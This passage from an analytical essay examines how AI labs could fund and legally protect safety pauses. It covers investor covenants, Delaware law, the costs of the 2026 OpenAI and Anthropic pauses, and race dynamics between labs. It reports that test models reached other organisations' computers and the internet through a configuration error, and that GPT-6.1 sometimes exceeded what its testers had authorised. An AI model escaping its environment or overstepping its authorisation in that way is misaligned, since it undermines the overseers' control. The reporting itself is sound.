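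The threshold applies only to suits about the balance. A shareholder with a much smaller holding can sue under federal securities law by claiming that the company misled the market. If a listed lab announced a pause and its share price fell, it could expect lawsuits over what it had told investors about its next model. Anthropic's warning that its decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests would help it defend against such suits.

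### Investing "in the spirit of a donation"

OpenAI's former capped-profit business included a limited liability company (LLC), a legal form whose owners can reduce or remove fiduciary duties by contract. The LLC's operating agreement, quoted by Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, warned investors that they could lose all their money. It added that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation" because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

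The warning came with legally binding terms. The company had no obligation to make a profit, and its duty to the mission came before any such obligation. A manager who delayed a product for the mission's sake was therefore doing what the investors had agreed to. A corporation has since replaced the LLC, and Delaware law gives corporations much less room than LLCs to reduce directors' duties by contract.

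OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) shows how such terms can bind each new owner of an investment. Aestas held equity for OpenAI's staff, and its members could not transfer their interests without the company's consent. Anyone who acquired an interest had to follow the agreement, even without signing it, and could not vote or inspect the books unless the company admitted them as a member. The agreement also prohibited transfers through an established securities market. These limits on trading helped the agreement bind every later owner, so a lab could not keep these terms and also list its shares.

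The agreement also required departing members to sign a general release of claims against the company within 60 days or lose all their units. After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take away former employees' vested equity. A lab can use contracts like this to protect itself from critics as well as from impatient investors, so a clause meant to protect a pause in scaling should cover only that.

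In November 2023, such terms left investors few grounds to sue the board that dismissed Sam Altman, but gave the board no protection against the employees' threat to leave. Aprill and colleagues also noted that even the most careful structure achieves nothing unless board members do their duty.

OpenAI appears to have dropped the warning when it changed its structure. Its description of the new structure does not repeat the warning, and the company now says publicly that all its equity holders own "the same type of traditional stock". The mission now comes before profit only in safety and security decisions.

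### Promises not to sue

An investor in a corporation can still sign a covenant not to sue. *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P., et al. v. Rich, et al.* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2023) is the most useful ruling on the limits of such a covenant.

Several venture funds had invested almost $39 million in Fugue, a cloud-security start-up. By 2021 it had failed to find a buyer and needed cash, and the funds did not want to put in more. The investor George Rich led a rescue of about $8 million. In return, the funds gave up their preferred shares and agreed to support any later sale that met eight conditions, such as equal payment for all holders of the same class of stock. They also promised not to sue Rich or his associates over such a sale, even for breach of fiduciary duty.

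Within a year, Fugue's board agreed to sell the company for $120 million, far more than it was worth at the rescue price. The funds then learned that, after a possible buyer had made contact, the three remaining directors had sold more shares at the old rescue price to a group that included Rich and another director. The three had also granted themselves large stock options. The funds sued, and the defendants relied on the covenant.

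The judge, Travis Laster, ruled that the covenant was valid. It covered one kind of transaction, described in detail, and experienced investors had knowingly accepted it to get the rescue done. He wrote that a broad waiver of all fiduciary claims "would be a non-starter" and that even a narrow one would probably be unreasonable if it bound retail shareholders. Anyone who relies on such a covenant must persuade the court that enforcing it is reasonable.

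Even so, Rich's side did not get the case dismissed. Delaware does not let a contract shield people from liability for intentional harm, and the funds had alleged facts from which a court could infer bad faith. The covenant still blocked claims that the directors had been careless or even reckless.

An investor's promise never to sue over anything the directors do for safety would probably be unenforceable, so a covenant about pauses would have to define a pause about as precisely as the Fugue agreement defined a sale. A pause is harder to define because its length and scope can change as the lab learns more, whereas a sale happens once and has a price. The covenant also would not prevent an investor from suing if they had evidence that the directors paused for a corrupt reason, such as pushing down the share price before buying stock themselves.

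The number of shareholders who sign also matters. Laster drew on an earlier Delaware case, Altor Bioscience, which upheld a covenant partly because other shareholders could still sue. If every owner of a lab signed, a court might decide that the covenants had in effect abolished the directors' duties. But a private lab doesn't need every signature, because the 2% threshold excludes small holders acting alone. OpenAI could ask only its largest investors to sign, and other shareholders would have to assemble $17 billion of stock to sue over the balance. It could also argue that the Foundation and two attorneys general would still supervise the directors.

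Employees would be harder to bind to such agreements. Laster said a court would be deeply sceptical of such terms in employee stock grants, because staff rarely negotiate the terms of their shares. Yet lab employees own a lot of stock, and a pause could cost them much of their savings.

### Promises by the company

Investors can promise only how they will use their own rights. They can agree to vote for particular directors, for example, but an agreement among investors cannot bind those directors in how they run the company. That requires a contract with the company, and before 2024 it was unclear how much of its board's authority a company could sign away.

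In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down parts of a contract that required the investment bank Moelis & Company to get its founder's approval for many board decisions. By August the legislature had responded by adding section 122(18) to the state's corporation law, which gives companies broad authority to contract with their shareholders (Hiatt 2025). According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a company may now agree with current or future stockholders to "restrict or prohibit itself from taking actions specified in the contract". The Delaware Code makes this an exception to the usual rule that the board manages the company.

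Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis decision in January 2026, but only because the shareholder had sued too late, nine years after the company signed the contract, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (2026). The court did not rule on whether the contract was valid. Cooley expects the ruling to make such challenges harder in practice, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026). This would help a lab that signed a safety agreement early, because an investor who ignored the agreement for years might be too late to challenge it when the lab paused.

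Under the 2024 law, a lab could promise a safety-minded shareholder not to train or release certain models without that shareholder's consent. Anthropic's trust could be that shareholder, since it owns the Class T share. But a cloud company or venture fund could use the same law to obtain the opposite promise, for example that the lab will spend a minimum amount on computing or will not delay a release without the investor's approval.

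A lab's certificate of incorporation offers some defence against an investor's demand for more scaling. *Redline showing revisions against bill form* (2024), a draft of the legislation, made contract terms that contradicted the certificate unenforceable against the company, and the enacted law kept this limit. OpenAI's certificate makes the mission the only consideration in safety decisions, so an investor would struggle to enforce a contract that put growth first in those decisions. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* adds that shareholders can still challenge what directors do under such a contract as a breach of fiduciary duty, so directors could not defend releasing a model just by pointing to the contract.

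An investor with few votes but strong contract rights could press a lab to keep scaling without owing fiduciary duties to the other shareholders. *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) examines whether such rights make an investor a controlling shareholder, who does owe those duties. Delaware's 2025 amendments tie that status largely to voting power, and an investor with less than a third of the votes generally does not qualify.

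### Money that arrives only if the lab changes or grows

The conditions attached to the labs' largest funding deals have mostly pushed towards growth. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would become debt unless it converted to a more traditional for-profit without caps on returns, according to Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that OpenAI had two years to convert before it would have to repay the money. In the spring of 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank announced that it and its partners would invest up to $40 billion, but would cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

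If OpenAI had missed both deadlines, it would have had to repay $6.6 billion and would have lost another $20 billion, a total greater than its 2025 revenue. Although the investors could not vote out the nonprofit's directors, they helped remove the profit caps by making their money conditional. The condition also gave the attorneys general more leverage, because OpenAI needed to know before the end of the year that they would not object. The recapitalisation closed on 28 October, two months before SoftBank's deadline.

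Other deals linked payments to commercial growth. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying in stages as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems. If OpenAI had paused its expansion, the investment would have paused too. The letter was not binding, and Nvidia later invested a smaller sum. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI at once and another $35 billion when certain conditions were met. In April it announced $5 billion for Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more tied to commercial milestones.

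A milestone on revenue or installed computing power penalises a safety pause in the same way as poor management, even if the investor would have approved of the pause. It can also deprive the lab of funding when the money would be most useful. Suppose an investor promises $20 billion at a valuation of $400 billion. If the lab's value rises to $800 billion, it can sell shares elsewhere at twice the price and has little need for the promise. If a pause cuts its value to $300 billion, the promised share price is higher than the lab could get elsewhere, but the lab has missed the milestone and the investor can refuse to invest.

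The agreement could instead extend the milestone's deadline if the lab pauses. The investor would still pay only for commercial success. An investor that fears abuse can limit the extension and require an independent party to confirm the reason for the pause.

### A clause that suspends the demand to scale

The draft below illustrates how a lab could combine these promises in one agreement. It is not taken from any lab's contract, and a real agreement would need many more definitions.

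An agreement could have investors give up their power to oppose a safety pause, which would begin when the company stops training or releasing a model and three evaluators certify that the model has reached a danger level listed in the agreement without the required safeguards. The company would choose one evaluator, the investors would choose another, and those two would choose the third. Nobody could replace an evaluator during a pause. While a pause lasted, investors would not vote to remove a director or end the pause, veto the pause or the spending and fundraising needed to carry it out, treat it as a default, or demand early repayment of a debt because of it. They would also agree not to sue the company or its directors over a good-faith decision to begin, continue or end a pause. Every deadline for a milestone payment would move back by the length of the pause. The pause would end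 when the evaluators certified that the safeguards were in place, or after 12 months at the latest, and the investors' promises would apply for no more than 18 months in any five years. Investors could transfer their shares only to buyers who sign the agreement, except in a sale on a public stock exchange.

The defined trigger and the reference to good faith come from the Fugue ruling. The time limits make the clause easier for an investor to accept and for a court to find reasonable. The lab could stay paused beyond these limits, but the investor would regain its rights after 12 months. Letting investors choose an evaluator protects them from a company that misuses the clause.

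Schedule A would be the hardest part to write. Like the trigger for a pause reserve, it would not cover an emergency such as the Hugging Face attack if it listed only test scores. It could also list serious incidents, such as a model escaping from its test environment, but the broader it became, the more it would resemble the general waiver that Laster said a court would reject.

### Buyers, a listing and the price

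A covenant not to sue binds only the people who sign it, so the draft requires a private buyer to sign before acquiring the shares. Delaware law allows shareholders to restrict transfers in this way. The restriction itself applies to later owners if the share certificate states it conspicuously or if they knew about it. OpenAI's old LLC agreement could bind new owners without a signature, but a corporation needs one.

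The clause would no longer cover most shareholders once a lab went public. People who buy shares on an exchange do not sign agreements with the company, and a Delaware court would probably not hold retail shareholders to a covenant they never negotiated. *Stealth Governance* (2022) describes shareholder agreements as largely, though not exclusively, a private-company practice, and venture investors' agreements usually end when the company lists. The Moelis contract shows that an agreement with one large shareholder can last for years at a listed company. A lab could therefore keep the clause binding on a cloud company that kept its stake, but not on public shareholders.

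The covenants would end when the company lists. Listing also lowers the threshold for suing over how directors balance competing interests to $2 million of stock, so far more people could sue. The lab would then depend on protections in its certificate, such as non-voting shares or a trust that elects directors, and on the courts' deference to informed boards.

The price of the clause depends on how much an investor expects to lose by signing it:

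discount = chance of a pause × fall in value × share of the fall the investor could have prevented

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance of a pause that would cut the lab's value by 30%, and that using its rights could prevent half of that loss. To give up those rights, it would want a discount of 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%, which is about $300 million on a $10 billion investment. At a company like Anthropic, where outside shareholders already have little power over the board, investors could prevent almost none of the loss, so the clause would cost the lab very little but also add little protection.

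OpenAI's experience suggests that more permanent limits cost more. Michael Labriola, a lawyer at the firm Wilson Sonsini, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would significantly increase OpenAI's value to investors. A clause that suspends some rights for a year should cost much less than permanent control by a charity, though investors might charge extra just because it was new to them.

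### Nobody has to invest again

The clause would not help a lab that ran out of money during a pause, because a contract cannot require new investors to buy shares. Existing investors could also comply fully with the draft and still decline to invest in the next round. Losing funding is a bigger threat than a lawsuit for a lab like OpenAI, which spends far more than it earns.

A lab can partly solve this problem by getting investors to promise the money before any pause begins. The agreement could require each investor to buy a fixed amount of new shares within 30 days of the evaluators' certificate. Private equity funds already make similar promises when they agree to pay for a takeover at a later date. The lab could not spend this money on chips while things were going well, as it could with cash in its own account, so the commitment would work much like a pause reserve held by somebody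 else.

The price of the new shares would determine who bore the loss. If an investor promised to buy $10 billion of stock at today's price and a pause cut the lab's value by 30%, the investor would pay $10 billion for shares worth $7 billion. With a 20% chance of a pause, the expected loss is $600 million, and the investor would want at least that much in return for its promise. If the agreement instead used the market price during the pause, the investor would expect to lose little, but the lab would have to sell a larger part of itself to raise the same amount.

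The promises would also have to be large, since Anthropic would need about $25 billion for a six-month pause. Few investors can keep that much money available for years, and a venture fund may have returned its money to its own backers by the time a pause begins.

An investor could also break its promise. It might argue that the evaluators had misapplied Schedule A or that the lab's situation had changed too much since the agreement was signed. The lab might win in court, but it would need the cash within months. The lab could ask the investor to back the promise with a letter of credit, under which a bank pays once it receives a specified document. The evaluators' certificate could be that document, so the bank would not have to judge the model's safety. But the bank would charge a fee and want security from the investor.

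Companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the investors best able to make promises on this scale. They also rent computing power to the labs, so they could give much of the same help by agreeing in advance to let the labs pay rent later.

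## The pauses of 2026: who decided them and what they cost

No AI lab has announced a clause like this or a pause reserve. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026, they covered the cost from their ordinary budgets. Their pauses are the best evidence so far of what a lab can afford without special arrangements. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which models being tested gained access to other organisations' computers.

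Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for completing them. Pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large amount of data, comes earlier and costs more. Most details of the pauses come from the companies' own accounts, mainly OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* is the source for the September pause, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) is the source for the delay to Anthropic's next model.

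| Lab | What stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research, work on products | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra | Smaller runs, preparation of the first Astra for release | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | Sales of existing models, apparently | 11 days, until 1 October |
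| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | No new date reported |
| Anthropic | Outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | Sales of released models | From late July until some time in August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments, the simulated tasks used in training | Other RL training | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
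| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Smaller research, sales of existing models | At least six weeks, from November to January |

### Work that stopped and products that did not

OpenAI kept working on customer-facing products during its August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but it did hold back one new product, Astra. The company slowed Astra's development on 7 August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, and released it on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra came from OpenAI's largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 chips, so even a wait of less than four weeks kept a very expensive model from earning money.

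The September pause was shorter but broader. OpenAI stopped training after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. The company announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

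OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after internal safety tests in which the model sometimes went beyond what the testers had authorised (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Shelving it probably cost OpenAI more than the other pauses did, because customers would have paid for it within weeks. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the lost sales.

Anthropic had begun slowing some of its work before the summer. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month, and found problems in more than a tenth of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

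In August Anthropic was less open about its pauses than OpenAI was. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks after the July incidents, so that pause had probably begun before Axios published the claim. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described Anthropic's pause as seemingly smaller than OpenAI's two-week stop.

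The delay to pretraining is different because no incident prompted it. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic wanted better security around the new model's weights and better alignment before starting pretraining, and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse more reliably. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following.

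### Who made the decisions

In its August and September posts, OpenAI writes that "we" paused and mentions no role for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the board or any funder. The SSC may have influenced the timing of Astra or GPT-6.1, but most of what OpenAI stopped was training, where the committee's authority is unclear. The company's Preparedness Framework had a more visible effect. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to have the right safeguards before going ahead, though OpenAI writes the framework itself.

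Anthropic's account does not mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust or the board, and the trust has no direct power over training. Anthropic credits its security team with directing the April effort, which took priority over research where necessary, so at least one decision came from well below the board. The trustees may have discussed these decisions privately with the company.

A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra.

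No funder is known to have objected to any of these pauses, perhaps because the pauses were too short to threaten returns. Managers chose them, and nobody with a vote had to overrule anyone. The pauses therefore don't show whether the SSC could force a longer one on an unwilling management, or whether Anthropic's founders could hold out against angry shareholders.

Anthropic's new shareholders could at least object by not buying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that the prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed, among its risk factors, a delay of "more than a month" to pretraining. Investors still paid more than the proposed price range. They may have judged that a few weeks hardly mattered at a company growing so fast, or they may not have read the disclosure.

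### The direct costs

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate covers only the investigation and is a tiny fraction of the company's yearly cash burn.

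Monitoring is a larger expense, and it continues after the pauses end. OpenAI now runs automated checks on RL training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and estimates that they add about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A lab that spent $5 billion a year on computing for this work would pay another $1 billion a year for monitoring.

Anthropic's April reassignment was cheap by comparison. If each of the 150 engineers cost $2 million a year, the assumption used earlier for SSI, three months of their time cost $75 million. Anthropic earned that in less than half a day in the third quarter. The features the engineers would have built were probably worth more, but nobody outside the company can estimate their value.

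Anthropic may have lost more by withholding its Mythos model from February to June than by any other act of restraint. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company as short of computing power as Anthropic loses less by withholding a model, because it can sell the same capacity to customers of its other models.

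Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the record is as good as Amodei makes it sound. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't see. The shortage of computing power could be one of those circumstances, although he doesn't mention it.

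### Revenue, fundraising and valuation

Anthropic's revenue shows no sign of damage from the pauses. In the third quarter, which included its August pauses, revenue was still about 12 times that of a year earlier. In November the company listed at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its shares rose about 7%, or more than $100 billion at the listing valuation, on 30 November, the day Amodei published his essay on the delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors like restraint, because the prospectus had already disclosed the delay and, as Tech Trenches noted, index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

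It is harder to tell what the pauses cost OpenAI. The reduced valuation of $1.25 trillion that it sought in the autumn was still almost 50% higher than its valuation in March. The pauses might have added to investors' doubts about the price, but OpenAI's losses and general nervousness about AI shares could explain those doubts on their own.

Altman gave up little by deciding not to list in 2026, because the company had not expected to list until 2027. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reported that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had told staff in August that a listing could come as early as 2027.

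### Why a long pause would cost more

These pauses mostly delayed models that were not yet on sale. Third-quarter revenue came from models the labs had trained earlier, and Anthropic kept releasing models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Customers deciding whether to renew in those months saw no gap in the product line.

The summer pauses also overlapped. Anthropic had stopped some of its own training while OpenAI was holding its largest run, so neither gave the other a clear chance to pull ahead. Anthropic's delay this winter is a better test of what a pause costs, because Google has kept going. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counted four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. But the effect on Anthropic's sales will not appear until the delayed model would have reached customers, some time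 in 2027.

A rough estimate is possible in the meantime. Revenue that grows about 12-fold in a year grows by a factor of 1.87 each quarter. If all of that growth came from new models, and a delay pushed back every later release by the same amount, then:

revenue with the delay = revenue without it ÷ 1.87^(length of the delay in quarters)

A six-week delay sets revenue growth back by 0.46 of a quarter, so a quarter that would have brought in $17 billion would bring in about $12.7 billion. A company holding around $250 billion can easily absorb that $4.3 billion loss. A six-month delay would cut the same quarter's revenue to less than $5 billion. Both estimates overstate the loss from slower growth, because part of Anthropic's growth comes from extra computing power rather than new models, and growth will slow anyway. But they also leave out customers who switch to a rival, and many more would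 switch during a six-month delay than during a six-week one.

Staff, suppliers and investors would also behave differently in a long pause. In a six-week pause, engineers can work on security without thinking about a new job, the lab pays its cloud supplier on time whether or not the chips are in use, and it doesn't need to ask funders for more money. Keeping staff, paying rent and raising money become difficult when a pause has no end in sight. None of the 2026 pauses reached that point, except perhaps the one on GPT-6.1.

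Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would use up half of it. A pause long enough to solve a difficult safety problem could use up all of it, and the formula above does not cover a lab that resumes work behind a competitor.

### What the leaders asked for before going further

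On 28 July, before OpenAI or Anthropic had announced a training pause, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

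The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The letter therefore does not commit anyone to slow down now, or to accept a fall in the value of their shares. It could still affect a board's control over its lab. In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated its board by threatening to leave, but a board that ordered a pause today would face employees who had publicly said that the ability to slow down was worth having.

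On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), arguing that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though without halting training. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, whatever its rivals did. He said that limits on the pace of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support because competition law restricts what rivals may agree. He argued that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Under this approach, Anthropic would bear the cost of its evaluator access alone, while the cost of slowing down would be shared across the industry.

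Altman agreed the same day that the labs needed to pace the frontier and promised the same access for evaluators. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added a day later that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting. He was referring to showing that OpenAI's models are safe and to shared standards for monitoring them. His position was not necessarily bolder than Amodei's, because he did not offer to hold back training for longer than a competitor would.

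Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right". Musk has a financial interest in the question, because a long pause might lead Anthropic to cancel its computing contract with his company SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but also wanted to speed up the spread of AI, and warned against leaving control to a handful of companies.

Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example supports letting each company decide for itself when to wait. But Zuckerberg could pause more easily than almost anyone else in the industry, because he controls most of Meta's votes and advertising funds the company.

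Other critics thought the call for pacing suited Anthropic too well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A joint limit would help a leader keep its position, whereas a pause by Anthropic alone would put that position at risk. Amodei therefore has a commercial reason to prefer a joint limit, though it would also do more for safety.

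In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He asked Congress to make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one, and to let an agency extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with safety research exempt. The difference between the two periods is a fair measure of how much longer Amodei thinks a lab can wait when its rivals must follow the same rule.

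Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's plan, arguing that rules written for labs with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out newcomers.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the plan far too modest. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and called for a pause in AI research as soon as possible to make room for an international deal. On the contract schedule worked out earlier, Anthropic would run out of money after about ten quarters without new training.

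## Which structures would hold while rivals keep going

Anthropic's cash could fund a pause of at most ten quarters, but its founders, staff, suppliers and shareholders would all have to tolerate a pause that long while rivals released better models. Five questions help compare how well each lab's arrangement would hold up. Can people who want to continue repeal or override it? Does it supply cash, or only permission to stop? Does it survive staff and partners leaving? Does it still work when the lab needs another funding round? Does it limit how far the lab falls behind a rival?

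| Arrangement | Can it be overridden? | Cash or permission? | If staff and partners leave | When the next round is due | Does it lessen the loss to a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Foundation and safety committee | Hardly by investors, but easily by directors who sit on both boards | Permission | Fails, judging by November 2023 | Does not help | No |
| Anthropic's trust and founders' share | Not by investors, perhaps by founders and employees together | Permission | Holds if the founders want the pause | Votes hold, but money may not come | No |
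| Pause reserve (no lab has one) | Yes, unless an outsider holds the money | Cash | Can pay people to stay | Works until it runs out | A little |
| SSI | Probably only by Sutskever | Cash | Untested | Does not help | Partly, as it has no customers to lose |
| DeepMind under Google | Yes, by Google | Cash, at Google's discretion | Untested in a pause | Needs no round | No |
| DeepSeek under Liang | Only by Liang | Cash | Untested | Liang can pay part himself | No |
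| Endowment or industrial foundation | Rarely, except by the foundation itself | Cash, but too little for a frontier lab | Untested at a lab | Helps a small lab | No |
| Investors' clause (no lab has one) | Not by those who sign, for up to 12 months | Permission, unless they promise money too | Does not help | Helps only with promised money | No |

Voting arrangements protect a pause much better from investors than from insiders. OpenAI's outside shareholders would have to be nearly unanimous to remove a director, and Anthropic's cannot outvote the founders. But under the same arrangements, managers can continue training if the people supervising them agree. One man probably decides at each of SSI and DeepSeek, so nobody can force him to resume work or hold him to a pause. DeepMind had the least protection, because Google owned all of it.

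Of the two largest independent labs, OpenAI gives its directors stronger legal protection for a pause, but Anthropic has stronger finances. In a long pause, OpenAI would run out of cash while its rule on safety decisions still protected its directors in court.

The staff who threatened to leave OpenAI in November 2023 had shares to sell. Anthropic's employees are in a similar position for now. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most existing holders must wait as long as 180 days to sell freely, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A pause that lowered the share price before May 2027 would therefore reduce savings that many of them could not yet turn into cash. Anthropic's partners AMD, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC also have two reasons to dislike a pause,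 because they bought shares in the private sale and earn money when Anthropic needs more chips.

Few of the arrangements help with the next round, though Anthropic will not need one soon and Liang could pay for part of DeepSeek's.

Nearly every entry in the last column is "no" because none of the arrangements affects what the rival does. Even Google and Novo Nordisk's foundation, which had been patient owners, became impatient once a competitor pulled ahead.

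### A race between two labs

Competition can make a lab less careful even without pressure from funders. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

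A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what the paper calls enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. To overtake, the follower must set its safety level just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

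s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises the safety level to 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, capabilities between 0 and 1, and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if nobody knows how capable any team is. If everybody knows, it averages 67%, because a leader who can see a close follower cuts precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for plans to publish more about each lab's progress, though the paper adds that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

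Investors do not appear in the model. A financing structure could affect the enmity, but a trust or foundation does not lengthen the lead. Managers whose shares would collapse if a rival won have a strong reason to prevent it, and trustees without shares have a weaker one. A mission can raise enmity too. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and someone who believes that will fear losing to such a state whether or not they own stock.

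If the earlier test of whether a lab can afford a pause also accounts for the lab's lead, it shows when the funders' penalty matters. In this example, which uses invented figures, Lab A is ahead of Lab B and is considering a six-month pause. Each month of the pause costs A $1 billion while it remains ahead, because a shorter lead wins fewer new customers. Once B has overtaken it, each month costs $5 billion, because existing customers leave. A's funders would impose an $8 billion penalty. A's leaders value the extra safety at $2 billion a month, or $12 billion in all.

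| A's lead over B | Lost position | Total cost with the funders' penalty | Total cost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 × $1 billion = $6 billion | $14 billion: A continues | $6 billion: A pauses |
| 2 months | 2 × $1 billion + 4 × $5 billion = $22 billion | $30 billion: A continues | $22 billion: A continues |

If A has a six-month lead, removing the funders' penalty is enough to make it pause. If A has a two-month lead, it would lose nearly twice as much by pausing as it thinks the safety is worth, even with no penalty from funders. Removing the penalty can change A's choice only when its lead is longer than four and a half months. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so on these figures a better financing structure would seldom be enough to bring about a six-month pause.

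The result depends most on the assumption that each month behind B costs A $5 billion. If customers were slower to leave and each month cost only $2 billion, the two-month case would come to $10 billion and A would pause once the penalty was gone. Nobody has measured this cost for a real lab.

B also has a choice. Suppose the labs are evenly matched and each values a joint pause at $30 billion, because neither would then build the dangerous model. A lab that pauses alone gains safety worth $12 billion but loses $30 billion of competitive position to its rival, which also benefits from the safety.

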